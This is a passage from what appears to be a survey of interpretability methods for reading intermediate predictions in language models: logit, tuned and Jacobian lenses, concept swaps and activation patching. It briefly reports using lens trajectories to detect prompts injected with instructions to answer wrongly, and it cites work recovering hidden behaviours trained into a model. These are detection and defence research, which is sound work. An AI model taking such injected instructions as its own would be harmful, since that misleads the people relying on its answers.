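If the scale stays fixed, subtracting the lens logits of neighbouring layers gives the share of the layer between them. So for a single token, the lens adds no information to a layer-by-layer list of shares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as an aggregate view of the stream and DLA as a way to isolate one layer or head.

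The lens also gives the same running total for every other token in the vocabulary, so it can show a word that the researcher never thought of. Attributing the logit difference between "8" and "6" cannot show the word "spider", but a lens might if the model represents spiders in a direction close to the unembedding vector of "spider".

The lens gives the same readings for both toy networks from the earlier section. If "8" and "6" are the only words in the vocabulary, each has a logit of 0 after layer 1, and "8" has a logit of 4 after layer 2. Adding "spider" to the vocabulary makes it the top word after layer 1 in both networks, although only network A uses it to reach the answer.

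### Where the logit lens fails

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes the logit lens as the model's own output formula with every later layer's contribution set to zero, which makes it a drastic kind of zero ablation. If later layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the lens leaves out a vector that the unembedding was trained to receive.

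The lens worked poorly on several models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues also found a systematic bias in the lens. They averaged each token's probability over many texts, for both the lens and the model's output, and measured the difference between the two averages with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4–5 bits for most layers. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, despite their very different sizes. A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the trajectory as a belief that changes with new evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which tokens later layers would make more likely.

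### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, corrects the stream before decoding it:

tuned lens(hℓ) = logit lens(Aℓhℓ + bℓ)

The vector bℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. The matrix Aℓ converts the format of layer ℓ into the format of the final layer. Each layer gets its own pair, while the model and its unembedding stay as they are. Training adjusts each pair to minimize

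KL(final prediction ‖ tuned lens prediction)

averaged over ordinary text. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. It also gave sensible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. But a learned correction could do this by using patterns that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests.

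The researchers searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model itself. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, even directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

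In the second test, the researchers checked whether a change at one layer affected the lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the layer's ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared the two effects. The effects agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

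These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses to make its prediction, but not that it shows what the model has computed so far. There is reason to doubt that it does, because it is always trained to match the final prediction. After layer 1 of network A, the stream holds "spider" and nothing yet in the "8" coordinate. A tuned lens can match the final output perfectly by learning to add 4 × spider to "8", which is what layer 2 does. It would then give "8" before the network has computed it. In a real model, one matrix can't imitate all the later layers, but training still pushes the lens toward imitating them. A later section compares the lenses directly on concepts of this kind.

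The tuned lens can also help detect altered prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. A detector trained only on the lens's layer-by-layer predictions for normal prompts recognized the altered ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that used the residual stream at a middle layer did just as well on those five, so decoding into words was not essential.

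They also defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. The model tended to learn prompts with greater depth later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks.

### Splitting the final probability

The lens gives a probability at each layer, but not a share for each layer. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, adapts integrated gradients to provide one. Let f(h) be the probability of the chosen token when the final normalization, unembedding and softmax act on a stream h. The method follows a straight line from one layer's stream to the next and credits the later layer with

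share of layer ℓ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(hℓ₋₁ + α(hℓ − hℓ₋₁)) · (hℓ − hℓ₋₁) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral depends only on its endpoints:

share of layer ℓ = f(hℓ) − f(hℓ₋₁)

Nguyen proves this to show that the shares add up to the final probability minus the baseline's probability, since the terms in between cancel. But f(hℓ) is the logit lens probability after layer ℓ, so each share is the difference between consecutive lens probabilities, except at the first layer, which Nguyen compares with an average stream. The default version of *IG-Lens* can therefore be computed by subtracting these probabilities, without gradients.

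Using probabilities instead of logits can change a layer's share. If a layer leaves the logit of "8" unchanged but raises that of "6", DLA gives it no share of the logit of "8". *IG-Lens* gives it a negative share because "8" has become less probable.

When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, 0.96 of the probability of "capital" had appeared by layer 12. Layer 12 was the first layer Nguyen selected, so this share covers everything the model did up to that point, not layer 12 alone. "Hanoi" consists of two tokens, "H" and "anoi", whose largest shares came at layers 15 and 16, the last two layers.

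Nguyen says the method ignores any effect a layer's output has through later layers, and accepts this in exchange for an exact sum. In both toy networks, where the only words are "8" and "6", the probability of "8" is 0.5 after layer 1 and 0.98 after layer 2. Layer 2 therefore gets 0.48 in both, and layer 1 gets no credit for writing the "spider" that network A needed. Nguyen mistakenly recommends DLA for measuring a layer's total causal effect, but DLA omits the same indirect effects. *IG-Lens* also proposes testing whether ablating the layer where a word becomes probable lowers that word's probability more than ablating any other layer, but reports no results.

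### Do models guess first and refine later?

Layer-by-layer predictions over many prompts suggest that models use their early and late layers differently. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models and concluded that early layers produce a guess that later layers refine. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% for the final prediction. About 80% of these early guesses changed by the final layer.

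It is doubtful that the model is guessing at that point. If the stream doesn't yet determine the next word, the tuned lens can best reduce its loss by giving an average of the likely final predictions, in which frequent words rank highest. An early "the" might therefore mean only that the next word is still undetermined. To check for bias in the lens, Gupta and colleagues trained another one in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence on training, and that token still ranked first in early layers. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of the lens's training, but it doesn't show that any later layer reads the guess and revises it.

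They also found that articles reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so nearer layer 20. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12, since "City" is easier to predict once the model has produced "New York".

On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the top-ranked letter kept changing after that. In a test that did not depend on the lens, the team took the stream at the last position of a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one. The switch came at about the depth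 where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so the lens had correctly located a change in what the model could still do.

The leading option often changes across layers even when the final answer is right. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) tracked the correct answer's margin through 9,000 runs of three models with 7–8 billion parameters. The largest group of runs was unstable across layers but ended with the right answer.

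In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) combined the logit lens with a causal test, skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the current prediction but had little effect on what later layers computed, and hardly any on later tokens. Around the midpoint, the logit lens predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

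DLA should describe late layers fairly well overall if they depend so little on each other that most of their effect on the current word is direct, but it is probably less accurate for particular answers. For example, Gao and Gao's label readers in Qwen3-4B are in the second half of the model but act mostly through later components. A later layer's output may change little overall and still change in the one direction that matters for the answer.

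Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used later layers for harder problems or for questions with more steps. They took this as evidence that the models do not solve subproblems and combine the results. But they measured how deep the influential layers were, and a model that completed two steps within its first half would not have scored higher on that measure.

### Correct answers that lose in the last layers

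A trajectory can also indicate where a model goes wrong. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and most models did little better than chance. Yet linear classifiers trained on the stream at the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

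Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on prompts that the models got wrong, and tracked the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the MLP block of the second-to-last layer, then by another 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block added about 7.5 points and the other late components added almost nothing. The team concluded that a few late components suppress a correct answer that the model already has.

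The evidence that the count is present is stronger than the evidence for suppression. The gap has to end above zero on these prompts because the researchers selected the ones with wrong answers. It can also widen because the wrong number gains probability, even if the right one loses none. The lens alone doesn't show that the correct count was ever ahead. Patching gave some separate support for suppression. When the researchers copied the output of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B from a run on the original word or letter into a run with a different one, the original answer became less likely.

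In other cases the correct answer clearly led at some layer. In one example from *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), the question was what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The truthful reply, that cats can't ask, led at a middle layer, but the model's final answer was "catnip". For other questions, the true answer was strongest in the earliest layers, or several answers competed throughout the layers.

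So there is no single depth at which models are most truthful. Ranade's method uses the shape of each trajectory to decide how to correct the final answer. It improved 15 models' scores on all three factual accuracy tests, by an average of 12 percentage points on the stricter of two measures. This is good evidence that the trajectories contain useful information about the right answer, regardless of why the models' predictions moved away from it.

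### Information that the trajectory carries unseen

A trajectory also holds information that nobody could see by looking at it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three models that process both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained classifiers to recover details of the scene from the residual stream, from the tuned lens logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the final logits. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

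| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the best layer | 85% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits at every layer | 62% | 1.13 |
| Final "yes" and "no" logits | 14% | 1.78 |
| As many top final logits as there are values in the trajectory | 85% | 1.27 |
| Baseline | 12% | 2.00 |

A classifier can learn much more about an object's colour from the "yes" and "no" logits across layers than from their final values, which contain almost no information about it. A person who watched "yes" gain on "no" would not see that the object was blue. The classifier could tell only because it had learned from many labelled images how colour affects the numbers. An equal number of final logits revealed more about the object's colour and nearly as much about the other objects, which makes the trajectory less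 special.

Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, look for patterns in whole datasets instead of single prompts. They treat the change in all the logits from one layer to the next as a vector, and summarize how consistent these vectors are and how much they turn with depth. By the running-total identity, each vector is roughly one layer's direct contribution to every word's logit. Across six languages and five tasks, they find regular patterns that single-number comparisons often miss, and they use the summaries to classify text as safe or unsafe.

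*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues, 2026) does this without decoding any words. It uses only the changes in the stream from layer to layer to separate valid from faulty reasoning, and reports better results than ordinary classifiers on the stream. Both approaches can detect that a run is unusual or likely to be wrong, but neither identifies the intermediate results that led to the answer.

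### When predictions are also steps

The difference between provisional predictions and steps is easiest to see in arithmetic. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used the logit lens and trained classifiers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it added multi-digit numbers. In early layers, the classifiers could recover the layout of the sum while the correct next token was still far from the top of the lens's ranking. In middle layers, they could recover the sums of individual digits and whether to carry a one. The correct token reached the top reliably only near the output. A carry is a step towards the answer but not a candidate for the next token, so it has no obvious place in a list of provisional predictions.

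*PatchLens* (2026) makes the general point that information a model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at an earlier one. A sequence such as "the", "6", "8" could therefore mean the model produced 6 as a tentative answer and then replaced it with 8. It could equally mean that separate layers added support for "8" while the model computed "spider" in a form the lens does not decode.

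The two sequences match when the model writes each intermediate result in roughly the format of an output word and later parts of the model read it from there. They also match when the task is to revise a guess, provided that later layers use the earlier guess and don't just add stronger support for a different answer.

Some tasks make the first case easy to check. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text, on a task where they apply a polynomial repeatedly. Every intermediate value is a token, and the researchers know what it should be. They use the lens to check whether the right values emerge progressively, as in a step-by-step calculation, or so early that the model has probably taken a shortcut. A value that appears in the right place and order is much better evidence of a step than a plausible-looking word,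 but researchers still have to change the value and see whether the answer changes.

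## Can concepts that the model never says be read from its middle layers?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, an alternative to the logit and tuned lenses. It ranks words by how much an activation would tend to make the model say them, now or later, across many kinds of text.

### Averaging over contexts

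A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t spreads through the remaining layers. It alters the final stream at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, its effect at t′ is the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

Jℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hℓ(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

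Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles a model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer, which they compute once and reuse for every prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the final normalization and the unembedding:

Jacobian lens logit of y after layer ℓ = u(y) · norm(Jℓhℓ)

If Jℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens also applies a matrix at this point, but one trained to match the final prediction.

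Without the averaging, the lens would be close to a form of attribution. On the spider prompt, slightly increasing the "spider" activation in the residual stream raises the logit of "8", because the model has to get from the animal to its number of legs. Gradient-based attribution uses the derivative that measures this effect. But most texts that involve spiders don't ask about legs, so the link from "spider" to "8" largely averages out over many texts. The average keeps the more general tendency of a "spider" activation to make the model say "spider".

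In toy network A, the "spider" coordinate is 1 after layer 1, and layer 2 adds 4 × spider to "8". The Jacobian for this one prompt therefore gives "8" a score of 4 and "spider" a score of 1. Now suppose layer 2 does this only for questions about legs, which make up 1% of texts. The averaged Jacobian then gives "8" a score of 0.04, while "spider" still gets 1.

Network B also writes "spider", but it computes "8" directly from "web". If this direct route is also active in 1% of texts, the network gets exactly the same scores. The Jacobian lens can reveal a concept that the tuned lens would hide, but it can't show whether the network uses that concept.

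Averaging over later positions also helps the lens detect concepts that the model is likely to say later but not next. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it reaches his surname, where "basketball" is an unlikely next word but a likely later one. Nanda points out that versions of the lens that use only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from the later positions.

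### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt: two-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry, and typos. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that the model should need but that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They checked whether this concept was among a lens's top k words at any layer, then combined the results for many values of k into one score.

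The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

In one of the two-step prompts, the intermediate concept is "Mars" and the answer is "red". Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth, from 0 to 100.

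| Lens | Top words on the "Mars" prompt | Prediction of the model's output | Recovery of intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Worst through most of the model | Best |
| Logit lens | Meaningless fragments below layer 58, later "Mars" and "red" | In between | Second |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 on | Best | Worst |

The two rankings are reversed. The tuned lens can predict from early signals that the answer will be a colour, and it then ranks the most likely colour first at every later layer. "Mars" appears in its list at some layers, but below words that fit the output. Someone who read only the top word would conclude that the model had computed the answer almost from the start and had no steps left.

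This is a problem for any method that judges an internal state by how well it matches the final prediction, because such a method scores better when it leaves out whatever comes before the answer. Direct logit attribution has the same problem, since it measures every component against the direction of the answer. A closer match to the output is therefore not evidence of a more faithful account of the steps, and in this comparison it came with a less faithful one.

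The comparison also casts doubt on what the tuned lens measures in early layers. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the activations, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector it adds to every activation. Its early predictions were therefore nearly independent of the prompt. If the same is true in the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, it could explain why frequent words ranked first in those models' early layers.

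The scores count only how often a lens includes the expected concept, not how often it also includes irrelevant ones. The researchers also decided beforehand which concept the model should compute. Testing whether a model uses "spider" on the way to "8" requires changing its internal representation of "spider" and checking whether the answer changes.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

For each word, the Jacobian lens defines a direction in the residual stream at each layer. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of the stream lies along each of the two directions, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the stream as it was. If V is the matrix with the two directions as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then

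c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where c holds the two amounts and c_swapped holds them in reverse order. They do this at every token position over a range of layers and let the model continue.

On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". The swap had the same effect in network A but not in network B.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step prompts, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions of the logit and tuned lenses succeeded substantially less often. Still, removing a concept along those lenses' directions had about half the effect on two-step prompts that removing it along the Jacobian direction had, so Barez and colleagues may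 overstate the problem when their survey describes the two lenses as largely unsuited to interventions.

A swap could also succeed because the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6". In that case, the researchers would have changed the answer directly without changing any intermediate step. To test this, they swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the concept swaps had worked by changing the answer directly, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

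The researchers also tested how much of a concept's influence runs through the directions that the lens can read. To find a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

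Over 90 two-step prompts, swapping the part of the concept that the lens can read changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as an ordinary lens swap (60%). Swapping the remainder, which the lens can't read, did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values, this fell to 6%. So the remainder's effect depended mostly on later layers rewriting the concept in a form that the lens can read. This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the model uses in its computation, at least on prompts like these.

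The same kind of swap also changed the model's output on tasks other than recalling facts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" before the model wrote the second line, the ending became "the morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

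Swaps were much less reliable for some types of concept. The researchers used the same word in prompts about different facts, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped it in each. The correct new answer came first in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The original number words were only weakly present in the lens, so the model may handle small numbers without these directions, or it may represent them in a form that the directions for number words don't match.

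### The order of steps in a calculation

Larger numbers can still appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. A person would work out 21, then 42, then 49. In the first third of the model, none of these numbers was prominent in the lens. All three then rose in the rankings together, but 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

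The order in which words reach the top of a lens's ranking could be an accident of how the lens decodes them, so the researchers checked it with a method that did not use the lens. They averaged the model's activations over many calculations in which the first result was 21, and over many in which it was some other number. Then they added the difference between the averages to the stream at one layer at a time. This changed the answer to the one implied by the other number, but only at around layer 71. The method worked for the second result at around layer 79, and for the final result only in the last layers.

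These depths match those found with the lens, and the match is better evidence of a sequence of steps than either result alone.

### "Spanish" is readable, but does the model need it?

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, followed by different tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

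| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language, such as "Spanish", appeared in the lens about as often in every kind of task. Swapping it almost always changed the answers to questions about the language but hardly affected continuations or the detection of a foreign sentence. For those two tasks, the model doesn't seem to use "Spanish" at the question tokens, just as network B doesn't use "spider". The swap wasn't applied at the passage's tokens, so the continuations may still have relied on "Spanish" there.

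Some information appears in the lens only when a task requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered "46". Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text. The model can evidently track line length without using these directions.

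The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words that the model was likely to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

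So a model may have done a computation even when the lens shows no sign of it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use these directions when an intermediate result must be available for whatever task is in the prompt, and bypass them in routine processing. The researchers cannot predict whether a model will use them on a new task.

### Longer words and early layers

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which limits the concepts it can identify. For a two-step question with "photosynthesis" as the intermediate concept, its closest match was the fragment "phot". Both its readings and its swaps were much less successful when the intermediate concept was several tokens long rather than one.

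Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with that word, and averaged the model's activations just before it. They then adjusted the averages to emphasize what distinguishes each word from the others. This lens could find "photosynthesis". In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the lens's direction for Tchaikovsky with its direction for Beethoven also changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for the first token of each name could not do this. But in early layers the template lens sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

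Another approach is to have a model describe an activation in free text. Patchscopes, for example, copies an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model decode it. Gurnee and colleagues say that these methods can express phrases and relationships that a list of single tokens can't, but that they take substantially more compute and are more likely to add things the activation doesn't contain. The Jacobian lens can also return words that make no sense, but it can't elaborate on them.

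In about the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. The concepts may not have formed yet, or they may be in a form that the lens can't decode because so many layers still follow. The researchers looked for a change at this depth without using the lens. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 on it was usually close to one country or the other. This suggests that something in the model changes where the lens starts to work, though it doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing worth reading.

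### Tests on other models

Nanda and two colleagues tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a lens that they computed from 25 prompts. The lens needs few prompts, since in Anthropic's own tests as few as ten were enough to beat the other two lenses. The results were mixed:

- The multilingual and typo tests replicated.
- Scores on associations looked poor, but the test accepted only one answer per prompt, and related words ranked much higher than others. Nanda counts it as a success.
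- Swapping the intermediate concept in two-step facts had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

The result for two-step facts is the most important evidence on whether the model takes separate steps. Nanda describes how the model could complete the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without doing so. It could connect champagne with a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, determine that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two would give "Paris" without "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because the directions for "France" and "Paris" would share the Frenchness. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier, which counts against this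 explanation. The results on Qwen fit the explanation rather well, and Nanda suspects that the test facts were too easy.

He is nonetheless convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens partly reveals it. He recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour, but expects many false positives.

An independent test on GPT-2 measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and computing the Jacobian lens from five times as many sequences made little difference. These results don't show that the Jacobian lens is worse at finding intermediate concepts. In Anthropic's comparison, it was also the worst of the three lenses at ranking the next token, but it was the best at finding intermediate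 concepts.

In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because the Jacobian lens averages over future positions and might be expected to do well on this measure. However, the words that follow are not the same as the concepts that a model uses along the way, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result still shows that the Jacobian lens is not better than the logit lens for every model and every purpose.

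Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a similar mixture of gains and noise in a practical task. They trained hidden behaviours into a 4-billion-parameter model, then searched the changes to its weights for words that would reveal these behaviours. The Jacobian lens gave the revealing word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined the layers, because the same unrelated words appeared in many layers.

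A refined version, the J++-lens, improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings. It groups activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines the averages with weights that reduce the influence of noisy ones. The weights are trained on questions with known intermediate concepts, such as how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. Success on similar questions is therefore less surprising than it would be for the original lens, but the hidden behaviours were unrelated to the training questions.

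### What the averaged Jacobian estimates

The lens started as a practical tool, and its mathematical meaning is less obvious than its formula. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an analysis that appeared in August and that they describe as still in progress, relate it to linear regression. Let f(h) be the average of the current and future final streams, as a function of an activation h. The best linear prediction of f(h) from h has the slope

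W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. The lens instead averages the local slopes of f. If p is the probability density of h, integration by parts gives

average Jacobian = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], with s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

average Jacobian = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

If activations were Gaussian, the lens would give the best linear prediction of the average future output. For other distributions, it can be far from the best linear prediction. For example, if f(h) = h² and h is a single number with a mean of 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 2 when h is Gaussian. When h follows an exponential distribution, the average slope is still 2 but the regression slope is 4.

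In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from the curvature of f were both smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that this explains the noise in early layers.

The theorem seems to conflict with Nanda's explanation of why the Jacobian lens surfaces more concepts than the tuned lens. He argues that regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, including the results of later computation, whereas a derivative measures only the effect of slightly increasing the concept. If the theorem applied exactly, this difference would not exist.

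In real models, regression and the derivative can differ for at least two reasons. Activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the final streams depend on the activations at other positions as well as on h. When those other activations vary with h, regression can attribute their effects to h, but the derivative holds them fixed. The tuned lens also has a different target, because it predicts only the next token and not an average over future positions. The theorem therefore doesn't make the two lenses equivalent, but it suggests that the difference between regression and derivatives is less fundamental than it sounds. The template lens may be an example, since it sometimes skipped to the answer even though Gurnee and colleagues justified it with the same identity.

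Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When the team kept only the largest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1% lowered the figure to 16.5. On two-step prompts, however, the original lens did slightly better than the 20% version, so the filter does not help with problems where the order of steps matters most.

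### Finding variables without the algorithm

The Jacobian lens can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a model's middle layers, but it doesn't show how the three are connected. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats a model's intermediate results as an unordered collection, although the model may organize them into roles and relationships. Nanda similarly objects that the lens finds variables, not algorithms. If it finds "21", researchers still don't know how the model computed 21 or which part used it next, unless they can work this out by changing the value.

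His own team found a possible exception. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence", and these appeared in the lens on ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks. They may mark an operation, working out what kind of text this is, rather than a result. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing them had little effect, and the researchers had chosen the prompts by hand because the tokens were prominent in them.

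Gurnee and colleagues partly worked out the algorithm Sonnet 4.5 uses to calculate (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each concept in the lens influenced the next, then tested these links by swapping concepts. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model therefore used each value as its place in the calculation requires. The word "doubled" also appeared, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation.

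The lens showed the sum 21 but not the addition that produced it, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so this addition probably took place outside the directions that the lens can read. Across the whole map, most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the residual stream that the lens could not label.

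## How are the links between steps traced?

Researchers have two main ways to find out whether "spider" led to "eight". In patching, they change one internal state and measure the effect on later computation. With attribution graphs, they calculate the strength of many links between internal states from a single run and then test a few of them.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the clean prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and the altered prompt has "builds anthills" in place of "spins webs", so that the answer changes from "8" to "6". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. During a run on the altered prompt, the researcher then overwrites one activation, such as an MLP block's output at "anthills", with the saved one from "webs". The rest of the model recomputes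 from there, and the researcher measures how far the output has moved towards the clean answer:

recovery = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_clean − m_altered)

Here m is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6". If m is 2 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the other way. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

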